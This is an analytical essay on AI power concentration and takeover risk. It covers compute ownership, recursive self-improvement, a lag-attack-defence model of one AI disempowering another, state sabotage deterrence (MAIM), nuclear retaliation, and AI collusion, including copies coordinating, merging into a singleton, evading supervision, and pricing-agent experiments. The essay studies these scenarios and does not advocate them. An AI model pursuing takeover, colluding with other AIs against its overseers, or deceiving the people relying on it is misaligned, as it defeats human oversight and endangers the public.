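Developers differ more in the number of chips they can use than in the quality of their models. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, equivalent to about five million H100s. The H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, is the standard unit of computing power. Epoch AI also calculates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

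OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their AI chips from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* lists Google among the suppliers. Google rents out many chips that its own laboratory, Google DeepMind, might have liked to use. A developer that depends on its competitors for chips would have trouble pulling ahead if they stopped supplying it. Google DeepMind doesn't have this weakness, because its parent company owns the chips.

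In one analysis, Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's total, which would be around two million. So no developer had close to 30% of the world's AI computing power, but Google DeepMind had at least a third of the four developers' combined share. Whether anyone is near Kokotajlo's 30% therefore depends on which competitors you count and on how much computing power goes to research, since these developers use a lot of theirs to serve customers.

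The gap between countries is much wider for chips than for models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei, a leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get memory chips from abroad. Chinese developers have other sources of computing power, including smuggled chips. Trade figures are consistent with more than $3 billion worth reaching China through Malaysia.

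Chinese models are only months behind despite this huge difference in chip production, which suggests that knowledge about AI spreads much more easily than the ability to make the hardware. The gap may not stay this small if AI systems take over the research. A country with ten times as many chips could then run ten times as many AI researchers of the same quality, and its lead in hardware might gradually become a lead in knowledge as well.

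### Models that outsiders cannot test

Nearly all of these comparisons use models that people outside the company can try. Epoch AI warns that the leading developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, or to keep an advantage. Its list includes a mathematics system from Google DeepMind that was unreleased in mid-2026 and had no score on the index.

If two developers release equally good models on the same day, but one finished its model six months earlier, they look level even though that developer is half a year ahead, or 7 to 8 points at the recent pace. A developer that releases each model as soon as it is finished may also appear to lead competitors that are still testing better systems. Frequent changes at the top of a public ranking can't rule out either possibility.

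Claude Mythos Preview shows that early access can matter. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that this model could find software weaknesses by itself, and that selected partners were already using it to find and repair them before the public had access. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious weaknesses in June, more than three and a half times the previous monthly record. Anthropic's partners used their head start for defence, but a group that wanted to break into other people's computers could have used the same few months to find and exploit such weaknesses.

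A developer can also use an unreleased model for its own research. Withholding the model for safety reasons does not prevent this, and may even increase the developer's lead if competitors have no similar model.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

The Epoch index began rising nearly twice as fast in 2024, and Epoch AI found a similar change in a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Both changes came around the time developers introduced *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and began to rely more on training by trial and error. A new method could have caused the acceleration without any help from AI systems doing research.

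If AI were greatly speeding up its own development, we would expect progress to keep accelerating. The best score on the index rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 161.3 in April 2026, or about 16 points a year, which is hardly faster than the pace since 2024. AI may still have contributed. Each new advance may be harder to find than the last, so developers might need more and more help from AI just to keep the pace steady.

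AI systems have had mixed results on tests of the skills that research requires. In one test, which Epoch AI developed with METR, they work without help for weeks to rebuild real computer programs from scratch, including some that are tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56% in mid-2026. In another Epoch AI test, models play a complicated board game repeatedly to show whether they improve with practice. By July 2026 they had shown little sign of improvement. An AI that writes excellent code but learns little from failed attempts could save researchers a lot of time but could not easily replace them.

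In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked what would happen if AI systems did replace them. They were interested in whether better software alone could produce runaway progress, with no additional chips. The answer depends on a number *r*, which is how many times the quality of the software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If software twice as good does research twice as fast, then

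time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one

If the first doubling takes twelve months and *r* is 1, every later doubling also takes twelve months. If *r* is 0.5, the next two take 24 and 48 months, so progress slows down even though AI does all the work. If *r* is 2, the next four take about 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. Runaway progress therefore requires both that AI can do AI research and that improvements don't become harder to find too quickly.

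Eth and Davidson thought the evidence from past software improvements made it plausible that *r* is above 1. They also considered two things that could slow the process, the months it takes to train a new model and the large amount of computing power that many experiments need, and thought developers might find ways around both. This is the most uncertain part of the argument, because nobody has had an unlimited supply of excellent researchers and a fixed number of chips. If experiments turn out to be the main constraint, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for the computing power to run them.

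With *r* at 2, even a short lead could become important. If a runner-up follows exactly the same path as the leader, three months later, it is on average a quarter of a doubling behind during the first doubling, which lasts a year. By the fifth, which lasts three months, it is a whole doubling behind, although the delay is still three months. Kokotajlo's example of the two cars shows the same effect. The runner-up could avoid falling further behind if it had access to the leader's discoveries, or enough extra chips to make up for its worse software.

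### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

States have several advantages over companies in pulling ahead. They start much larger, and they can ban chip exports or bring several laboratories together. They can also tax an economy that AI has enriched and use the money for a secret project, which would then not have to rely on private backers who might be unable to keep up with a booming economy.

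In another 2025 analysis for Forethought, Davidson examined whether one country could outgrow all the others without fighting them. Ordinarily, a rich country does not pull away from the rest if they all grow at the same rate. Davidson argued that AI could change this by making growth speed up as an economy gets bigger. Once AI systems and robots can do nearly all the work, a larger economy can build more of them, and some of them can invent better ones.

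The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world is about three times as large. If the American economy started to double every year while the others kept growing by 3%, it would be larger than all of them combined in less than two years, and ten times as large in about five. But if the others also started doubling every year, one year after the United States did, the American economy would rise from about a third of their combined size to about 65% and stay there.

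If growth kept speeding up for everyone, the leading economy would pull further ahead even if the others' delay stayed the same. Suppose the other countries followed the American path exactly, always a year behind, until economies were doubling every three months. The American economy would then be growing sixteenfold in a year, and would be more than five times as large as all the others together.

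This depends on several strong assumptions, including that robots could build factories, mines and power stations nearly as fast as AI systems could design them. Denain and Ho, two researchers at Epoch AI, complain that dramatic predictions about AI often consider only how capable the systems will become, not how hard the technologies would be to build. A power station that takes years to build would slow the growth of any economy that needed it, however clever its designers were.

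The growing country would also have to keep most of the benefits at home. If it sold its AI systems abroad, or if foreigners could invest in its companies, other economies would share in the growth. No country currently has the whole AI supply chain. Nvidia is American, but factories in Taiwan make its most advanced chips, using machines from the Netherlands. If the United States tried to outgrow everyone else, it would still need some foreign suppliers, at least until it could make these things itself.

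A country can also pull ahead without any one developer doing so. If three American companies had equally good AI when the United States outgrew the rest of the world, no foreign state could restrain the country, but the companies could still restrain one another and the government might restrain all three. To escape comparable opponents altogether, one AI system would have to overcome those at home as well as those abroad, perhaps by winning at home first and then relying on the country's size.

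## Could rivals and states respond before a lead became permanent?

To make its lead permanent, an AI developer that had pulled ahead of the others, or its AI, would still have to overpower everyone else before other AI systems could protect themselves or governments intervened. A three-month lead would be enough if this took a week, but not if it took two years.

### A race between attack and defence

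The *lag-attack-defence model*, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein posted as a draft for comments, makes this comparison exact. In the simplest version, there are two AI systems that seek power. The first attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. An attack permanently disempowers an opponent that has not finished its defence and does nothing to one that has. The model uses four lengths of time:

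- T, the takeoff time, is how long an AI takes from its creation until it is free to pursue its own goals and able to plan an attack or a defence.
- L, the lag, is the time between the start of the first AI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- A, the attack time, is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- D, the defence time, is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and put up a defence.

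If the clock starts when the first AI's takeoff begins, its attack comes at time T + A. The second AI starts L later, so its defence is ready at time L + T + D. The first AI therefore ends up alone if

T + A < L + T + D

Subtracting T from both sides leaves

A < L + D

A longer takeoff delays the attack and the defence equally, so it doesn't affect which comes first. The second AI has to make up for its late start, and if defence takes longer than attack, it would lose even if both started at the same time.

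Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein represent each with a bell curve and calculate how likely the condition is to hold. The table shows two of their cases that have opposite results, with the average for each time and the standard deviation in brackets.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the first AI ends up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | Nearly 100% |
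| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.3% |

If the unit is days, the second AI in the top row finishes its defence 63 days after the first AI's takeoff ends, 57 days too late. In the bottom row, the second AI finishes in 18 days and the attack takes 30, so it has 12 days to spare. The uncertainties combine to a standard deviation of about 4.4 days, so the attack would succeed only if the times were very unusual. The slow attack matters more here than the short lag, because the first AI would win this race too if its attack took six days.

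Takeoff time cancels out only because the model assumes that it is the same for both AIs. If the first AI took 90 days and the second took only 30 by copying it, a 60-day lag would disappear by the end of takeoff. The second AI would have its three-day defence ready before the six-day attack. A longer takeoff leaves more time for copying, so its length could affect the outcome.

Bostrom thinks the shape of the takeoff matters as well. Suppose an AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to become a strong superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start would then become a strong superintelligence three months before its rival began driving most of its own improvement. That gap doesn't matter in the model, where a finished defence stops any attacker, however intelligent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that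 the gap would matter if the chance of success depended on relative strength, as it does in contest success functions.

### What the model leaves out

The model's lag is the time between the creation of one AI that plans strategically and seeks power and the creation of another. The current gap between developers on benchmarks doesn't measure this, because two products can be four months apart on a set of test questions without either being such a system. The lag could be years if the last step needs an idea that only one developer has, but if it only needs more chips, the developer in second place might take that step within days of the leader, or even first. Takeoff also doesn't end until an AI is free to act, so a developer that keeps its best system contained for testing could lose its lead to a careless competitor.

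The model defines an attack as permanently disempowering an opponent, which assumes that such an attack exists. A rival whose data centres were destroyed might still have its staff, its backups and a government willing to pay for new data centres. If each attack sets the rival back one month and the leader can attack every two months, the rival still advances at half its normal speed. To hold the rival in place, the leader would have to set it back two months with each attack and never stop attacking. RAND, an American policy research organisation, argues that a company or country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it is even modestly better at withstanding disruption and managing risk.

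The second AI also starts with no defences, although its developers could secure their computers long before its takeoff. If this preparation gives the second AI a head start of H days, the first AI wins only if A < L + D − H. In the 60-day case, a head start of more than 57 days would save the second AI. But H is measured in days of work by a very capable AI, and people might need years to do the same work.

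The model is about AI systems fighting one another, so it leaves out armies and nuclear weapons. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict between AI and humanity would be much more like a conventional war, and they recommend other models for it. The near-certain victory in their first case is therefore over one other AI. The winner might still face almost two hundred governments, two of which have thousands of nuclear weapons each.

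### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

If AI speeds up attacks more than defences, an attacker can win with a smaller lead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite research suggesting that attackers have the advantage in computer security, at least when neither side invests much. If an attacker and a defender each have time to find one flaw in a program, the defender repairs the one it finds, but the attacker has probably found a different one. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that the advantage can shift to the defender as both sides invest more, because a defender that finds nearly every flaw leaves the attacker little to exploit.

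Suppose an attacker and a defender search a program independently and are equally good at finding flaws. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker's chance with 10 flaws | Attacker's chance with 1,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | Nearly 100% |
| 50% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 61% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | 9.5% | Nearly 100% |
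| 99.99% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

If a program has ten flaws, better searching on both sides helps the attacker until each side finds half of them, and helps the defender after that. If it has a thousand, the defender gains almost nothing until its search is close to perfect. AI might eventually make software very secure, but a dangerous period could come first, lasting longest for the biggest and messiest systems.

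Organisations disclosed a record number of software flaws in June 2026, which is encouraging, but finding a flaw protects no one until someone writes a fix and users install it. An attacker needs only one important machine that nobody has updated. A developer trying to dominate the others, or an AI acting against its developer's wishes, also would not give defenders the head start that Anthropic gave its partners.

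### Deterrence by sabotage

States can act against a rival's AI project before it is finished. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the project. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

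If the United States were about to build a superintelligence alone, China could not trust a promise to use it peacefully, and would also be in danger if the Americans lost control of the system. China would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one. Either could start by secretly corrupting a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. If both governments expect this, neither should try to race ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives precedents for such sabotage, including the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear weapons project and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme.

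Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM would stop a project before it succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore think critics are wrong to judge MAIM by nuclear standards. For example, a victim of sabotage may not know who was responsible, but the risk of sabotage can still discourage it from racing. MAIM is also a form of balancing, but it avoids the common problem of having to wait for a coalition, because a single capable state can carry it out.

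### Would states know when to act?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI advances in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest drawing the line at AI systems that do AI research entirely by themselves. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. It also predicts that automation will increase smoothly, which would make it hard to tell when even this line had been crossed.

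Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is limited because everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, while a company could automate its research inside a building that looked the same as before.

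AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the things spies can most easily count, such as chips and data centres, are unreliable signs of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less computing power than they expected, partly because of better algorithms. A state that relies on such signs might miss a real bid for dominance, or bomb a data centre meant only for ordinary online services.

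Inspections would help, and the proposal's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because without inspections a state can't detect what it is threatening to punish, so its threat isn't credible. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence, and that poor visibility would make an AI race dangerous with or without MAIM. The second answer is fair but gives no reason to expect deterrence to succeed.

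States have their best opportunity to intervene during takeoff, so its length matters a great deal to them, even though it does not affect the outcome of a race between two AIs. If takeoff lasts six months and a government needs four to be sure what is happening, it has two months left to act. If takeoff lasts a week, the government may not learn of it until it is over.

Openness can also make an attack more likely. In a later version of their model, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that an AI is less likely to attack if it doesn't know whether it is ahead, because a rival might strike first while it prepares. They therefore recommend making AI systems less certain of their position, while Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to see one another's projects clearly. Which approach is better depends on whether the two sides can make deals that last. Clear information helps them reach a bargain, but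 Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that a leader could accept concessions and then attack. Governments that can inspect each other's data centres have a better chance of keeping a bargain than two AIs that will meet only once.

### Would sabotage stop a project or only slow it?

Developers could make sabotage harder by training a model across many scattered sites or putting their data centres underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's largest projects need enormous buildings that give off too much heat to hide easily, and that protecting them would slow a developer down. AI projects may not stay this vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if they become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states will be able to threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

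Even successful sabotage may only delay a project. Engineers who find that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. MIRI adds that in simulated crises, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI progress but never stopped it.

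Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state threatened with an attack on its AI programme might as well carry on and hope, because it loses the programme whether it gives in or is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this passage and reply that the state would still have to spend heavily on protection, and that carrying on would warn everyone else of its intentions.

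A delay could be more useful than MIRI suggests. In the 60-day case, sabotage that delayed the first AI's takeoff by more than 57 days would give the second AI time to finish its defence. But if both sides sabotage each other equally, the lag stays the same and neither gains protection.

Sabotaging a rival's AI project could also start a war. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the American government declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to start with mild sabotage and increase it gradually, so that the other side has time to back down. This depends on both governments recognising which attacks are mild, which becomes harder as AI data centres increasingly serve armies and ordinary businesses as well as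 researchers.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that China would sabotage American projects enough to delay them by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are personal guesses, but they show that a plan can be unlikely to work even if each step is more likely than not.

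*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making sabotage less tempting by making the AI industry more resilient, so that the United States could ride out an attack. This conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which needs each side's projects to stay vulnerable. The case for sabotage over resilience is stronger if a rival's lead would be permanent rather than temporary.

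### What nuclear weapons add

Nuclear weapons already exist, so their owners would not have to invent a defence in the few days after a rival's takeoff. They also make a failed attack much more costly. In the version of their model where AI systems weigh up the consequences, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the leader to attack in nearly all cases unless failure carries a substantial penalty. If its chance of success is p, it attacks when

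p × value of winning + (1 − p) × value of failing > value of not attacking

Suppose a potential attacker values sole control at 100, peaceful coexistence at 60 and an ordinary failed attack at 40. It attacks if its chance of success is above 33%. If failure instead means nuclear retaliation, which it values at −900, it attacks only if that chance is above 96%.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a race to build AGI lacks any such protection, because a leader that controlled its AGI would dominate its rival in every field and leave the rival unable to strike back. This assumes that the leader could neutralise weapons its rival already has. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could do so reliably. States can keep their launch systems off outside networks, and tiny drones sent to jam every missile would probably miss some, perhaps leaving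 dozens of warheads ready to fire.

If a country has 500 warheads and an attacker can disable each with 99% reliability, five survive on average, and the chance that none survives is below 1%. For a 90% chance of disabling them all, the attacker would need a reliability of about 99.98% per warhead. These figures assume that each warhead fails or survives independently, but a single flaw in the command system could disable hundreds at once. Whoever led in AI would therefore have more to gain from corrupting the orders than from finding and disabling individual missiles. Missile defences that stopped nearly every surviving warhead would have a similar effect to disabling them before launch.

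A leading AI could also ignore the threat of nuclear retaliation if it had little to lose. A government that controlled a superintelligence would still have cities to protect. An AI acting alone might not care about the people in those cities, but it would need their power stations and chip factories until it could replace them. Retaliation might hit the wrong target. If an AI running in American data centres turned against everyone, Russia could not bomb the data centres without attacking the United States, whose own government might be trying to shut the AI down.

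The threat of nuclear retaliation also has to be believable as a response to what the leader actually does. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin when only the United States had atomic weapons, because it did not expect a nuclear war over a blockade. A leader that invaded a nuclear-armed country would face an obvious risk of retaliation, but one that sold its AI to that country's banks, power companies and ministries could become very hard to resist without doing anything that seemed worth a nuclear war.

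## Would several AI systems act as rivals or as one agent?

Calculations about coalitions and races usually count each AI system as a separate side, which may be wrong. Suppose a government relies on three AI systems to restrain a fourth, and all four are equally strong. Under the contest formula with m = 2, the fourth has a 10% chance of beating the other three together. If two of them secretly join it, the three have a 90% chance of beating the one that stays loyal. Rough parity therefore depends on the systems opposing each other, not just on their having similar ability.

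*Collusion* is cooperation between supposed rivals against the interests of those who rely on their rivalry. Two builders collude when they agree which of them will submit the lower bid. Two AI systems would collude if one was supposed to check the other's work but deliberately let mistakes through.

### What the systems have in common

A developer can run thousands of copies of one model at once. The copies share the same knowledge and flaws, so if one would cheat its owner in some situation, the others probably would too. Different models from one developer are less alike, but the same staff usually train them by similar methods on overlapping data. Rival developers want to beat each other, but their models still learn from much of the same internet text and published research. Models that serve rival states have the least contact with each other and the owners most hostile to one another,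 and either government would presumably shut down a system caught helping the enemy.

Whether AI systems with rival owners act as rivals themselves depends mostly on whether each system pursues its owner's interests or goals of its own, and on whether those goals clash with the other system's. Two copies of a chess program play as hard against each other as against anyone else, because each plays to win for its own colour. Two systems with completely different designs might cooperate if both had the goal of escaping human supervision.

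### Why AI systems might combine more easily than people

People who conspire can't directly know what the others are thinking, but a copy of an AI model can guess what another copy will do by considering what it would do itself.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does. But if the other player is a copy, and a player expects it to make the same choice with probability q, the expected payoff is 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating then looks better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

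Philosophers disagree about this reasoning, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Copies also differ in practice, and 71% is well short of perfect agreement. Developers usually add some randomness to a model's output, and two copies that have spent a day on different tasks have read different things.

AI systems may also be able to inspect each other's code. A program could contain an instruction to cooperate with any program that has the same instruction, and other programs could verify this by reading its code. People can sign a contract, but their signatures don't prove that they intend to keep it.

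Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, went further. Two companies that want to work together can trade, which means bargaining and enforcing contracts, or merge, which brings coordination costs inside one firm. Dai suggested that two AIs could avoid most of these costs by building a third AI to serve both of them and giving it everything they own. If U_A and U_B measure how well the two AIs' goals are satisfied, the successor would maximise

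w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

where w is the weight they have agreed to give A's goals. Each AI would only have to check the successor while they were building it. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running, since an existing AI could display one program and run another.

If Dai is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton. He thought the process might stop at two groups if minds couldn't merge directly and instead had to rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal. They would need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so, and with only two groups left, nobody could fill that role.

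### Agreeing on terms and keeping to them

Any deal between rivals involves two problems. They have to bargain over the terms, and then they have to enforce them.

Suppose two AIs control 100 units of resources between them, and a fight would destroy 20. If A has a 60% chance of winning what is left, it can expect 48 from fighting and B can expect 32. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives A between 48 and 68. They would have to bargain over where in that range to settle, and bargaining can break down if each exaggerates its strength to get a better share. A deal can also be hard to enforce. If B hands over its computer chips now in return for later protection, A may break its promise once B is too weak to resist.

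Merging would solve the enforcement problem, because neither AI would keep anything to cheat with, but they would still have to bargain over w, the weight their successor gives to A's goals. This is harder than it looks. Suppose A wants telescopes, B wants particle accelerators, and the successor can build 100 machines in any combination. If w is 0.6 and every extra machine is worth as much as the one before, each telescope adds 0.6 and each accelerator adds 0.4. The successor would build 100 telescopes, and B would get nothing despite its 40% weight. B should instead insist on a lottery that gives it a 40% chance of deciding what to build. A mixture makes sense only if extra machines become less valuable. If the value of a collection is the square root of its size, the successor would build about 69 telescopes and 31 accelerators.

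Inspection and merging therefore help AIs more with keeping deals than with making them. AIs might also bargain better than people, perhaps because they could agree on a more accurate prediction of who would win a fight, but this argument is weaker than the one about enforcement.

### Obstacles to a conspiracy of AI systems

Nobody can merge today's models in the way Dai described. A language model consists of billions of numbers, none of which specifies its goals, so there are no explicit utility functions to average. Researchers do blend models that started from the same base by averaging those numbers, but this method can't give two sets of goals agreed weights. Future systems might keep their goals separate from their other components, and the ability to merge might even give them an advantage, but this is speculation because no such designs exist.

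Inspecting code may not reveal much either. Computer scientists have proved that no method can predict how every possible program will behave. Some programs are simple enough to check, but large neural networks are not, and one could behave well in every test yet act differently in a rare situation. Copies have an advantage here as well, because two systems that could compare their numerical weights could confirm that they were the same model without understanding how it worked. Each would still have to trust that the other was running the version it displayed.

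Human supervision could also keep systems apart. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't. He also expects the ability to coordinate with other AIs to be important for competitiveness. If so, competition would give owners a reason to relax the supervision that prevented a merger.

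A less technical objection is that conspirators have to trust one another. In the discussion under Jenner and Treutlein's reply to Grace, one commenter compared AI collusion with military coups. Better weapons have made soldiers vastly more powerful than civilians, but a soldier still can't take over a country without the support of a large part of the army, and many coups fail because the plotters can't coordinate. Everyone who joins a coup relies on people who have just shown they will break their oaths. AI conspirators would similarly know that their partners were willing to deceive the people they worked for.

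Whether a plot among AI systems stays secret depends on how many systems are involved and how different they are. Suppose each system has a 5% chance of reporting the plot. If ten systems decide independently, the chance that none reports it is about 60%. With a hundred, it is about 0.6%. But if the hundred systems are copies that all react in the same way, the chance is still 95%.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler relies on this kind of difference to argue that developers can prevent collusion. They can use systems that differ in design, training and knowledge, and give them different roles, so that one proposes a plan and others get credit for finding faults in it. They can also limit what the systems remember and which of them can communicate. His proposal can work even if no single system is trustworthy, as long as the systems don't all fail together.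 It is expensive, because developing ten models that are really different costs much more than running one good model in ten roles.

### What cartels and pricing experiments show

Human firms have been testing how well rivals can collude for a long time. A *cartel* is a group of firms that agree to fix prices or divide up a market. The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the research on cartels in 2006 and found that they lasted about five years on average. Some broke up within a year, and others survived for more than ten. Members did cheat, but the biggest problems were new competitors and the need to renegotiate when conditions changed. So bargaining seems to be at least as hard as enforcement, even for firms that can't go to court over a broken promise. (These figures leave out any cartels that nobody ever discovered.)

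An average of five years makes a permanent conspiracy less of a worry, but AI systems may only have to cooperate long enough to take over, which could require only weeks.

Pricing programs can keep prices high without any agreement. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two simulated sellers set prices using *Q-learning*, a simple trial-and-error learning method. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts that such sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one undercut the other, its rival punished it with lower prices, and then both returned to the high price. Other researchers have argued that results like this can also arise without coordination, because the programs stop experimenting too early.

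Sara Fish and colleagues later put GPT-4 in charge of the sellers for 300 rounds and told it to maximise long-run profit. It soon reached high prices too, although small changes to the wording of its instructions affected how high they were. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this autonomous collusion because nobody designed the agents to collude.

All of these sellers ran the same program as their competitors. Lee tested models from rival developers by giving four simulated firms the cheapest current versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. The firms couldn't communicate, and each saw only the last 20 rounds of prices, its own results and its own short notes. Lee tried eleven combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each.

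In this market the competitive price is 1.33 and the price that maximises the firms' joint profit is 2.05. Each firm earns about 0.08 a round at the competitive price and 0.20 at the higher one. A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 makes 0.34, a gain of 0.14 for that round. If the others respond by competing from then on, it loses 0.12 in every later round. A firm that cares about more than the next round or two should therefore keep its price high, even without a contract.

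When all four firms used the same model, those using Claude captured 79% of the possible gain from colluding, Gemini 72%, DeepSeek 24% and GPT none. GPT's result came from prices that drifted above even the monopoly price and drove customers away, not from stronger competition. Mixing the models did not reduce collusion on average. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets using the same models, and markets that included Claude were less collusive. The only mixed market that was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market was the one where each firm used a different model. When two of the four firms used GPT, prices never settled.

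This is some evidence that systems from rival developers can end up acting together, but it may not show a strategy. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, so it did not enforce the high price very strictly. The models were also cheap versions that Lee had set to do as little reasoning as possible.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers in other ways. They mostly used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level.

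| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one interested only in quick profits | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results support part of Drexler's case. Differences in aims, information and basic method weakened collusion, but a difference in size did not, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Adding sellers weakened collusion only after the third. Lee's four copies of Claude colluded far more successfully than four of these agents, so the number of systems needed to break up collusion seems to depend heavily on the model.

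*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of the same model with pairs from different developers in a game where firms choose quantities rather than prices. Lee reports that the mixed pairs colluded about as much as the matched ones. Telling the models not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. Different roles may not prevent collusion either. In work by Affonso, which the paper cites, online platforms and sellers independently learned to jointly exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants.

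Evidence from real markets is more limited but supports the same conclusion. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that in local markets with two stations, profit margins rose when both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

In all of these cases, the systems did what their owners wanted. A seller's AI that keeps prices high serves the seller at customers' expense. The experiments show that AI systems with competing owners can stop competing when this benefits both owners, but not that an AI would act against its own owner's interests to help a rival's AI. That kind of collusion would matter most if people were relying on AI systems to restrain one another.

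### Do models cooperate with their copies?

Researchers have also had models play games in which cooperating means giving something up. In a *collective-risk dilemma*, players contribute to a shared fund, and everyone may lose what they have kept if the fund falls short. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested five models in groups of six, with copies of themselves, with another model, or with partners that followed fixed rules. Most models contributed roughly their fair share even when there was no risk, so they seemed to contribute out of habit.

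A model that cooperates only when it benefits may behave just like one that always cooperates when it plays with copies of itself, so watching copies play together can't show which kind it is. The difference matters a great deal for collusion, because a system that cooperates with everyone out of habit will also cooperate with people, while one that cooperates only when it benefits might form a coalition against them.

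Cooperation can also depend on details that seem unimportant. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When GPT-OSS-20B answered without reasoning first, it cooperated 87% of the time with no history and about 25% of the time with 80 rounds. Two other models cooperated almost always, regardless of how much history they saw. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason were more likely to free ride in games where players contribute to a shared good. If that carried over to more capable systems, they might be worse at conspiring than simpler ones.

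Competition between groups may have the opposite effect. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), two of the three models tested kept cooperating within their own group only when they played repeatedly and also competed with another group. If this applied to states, hostility between two countries might make each country's AI systems cooperate more with each other but not with the other country's. No experiment described here tested that directly, and all of these games are much simpler than anything a government would use AI for.

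### What the attack on Hugging Face shows about copies

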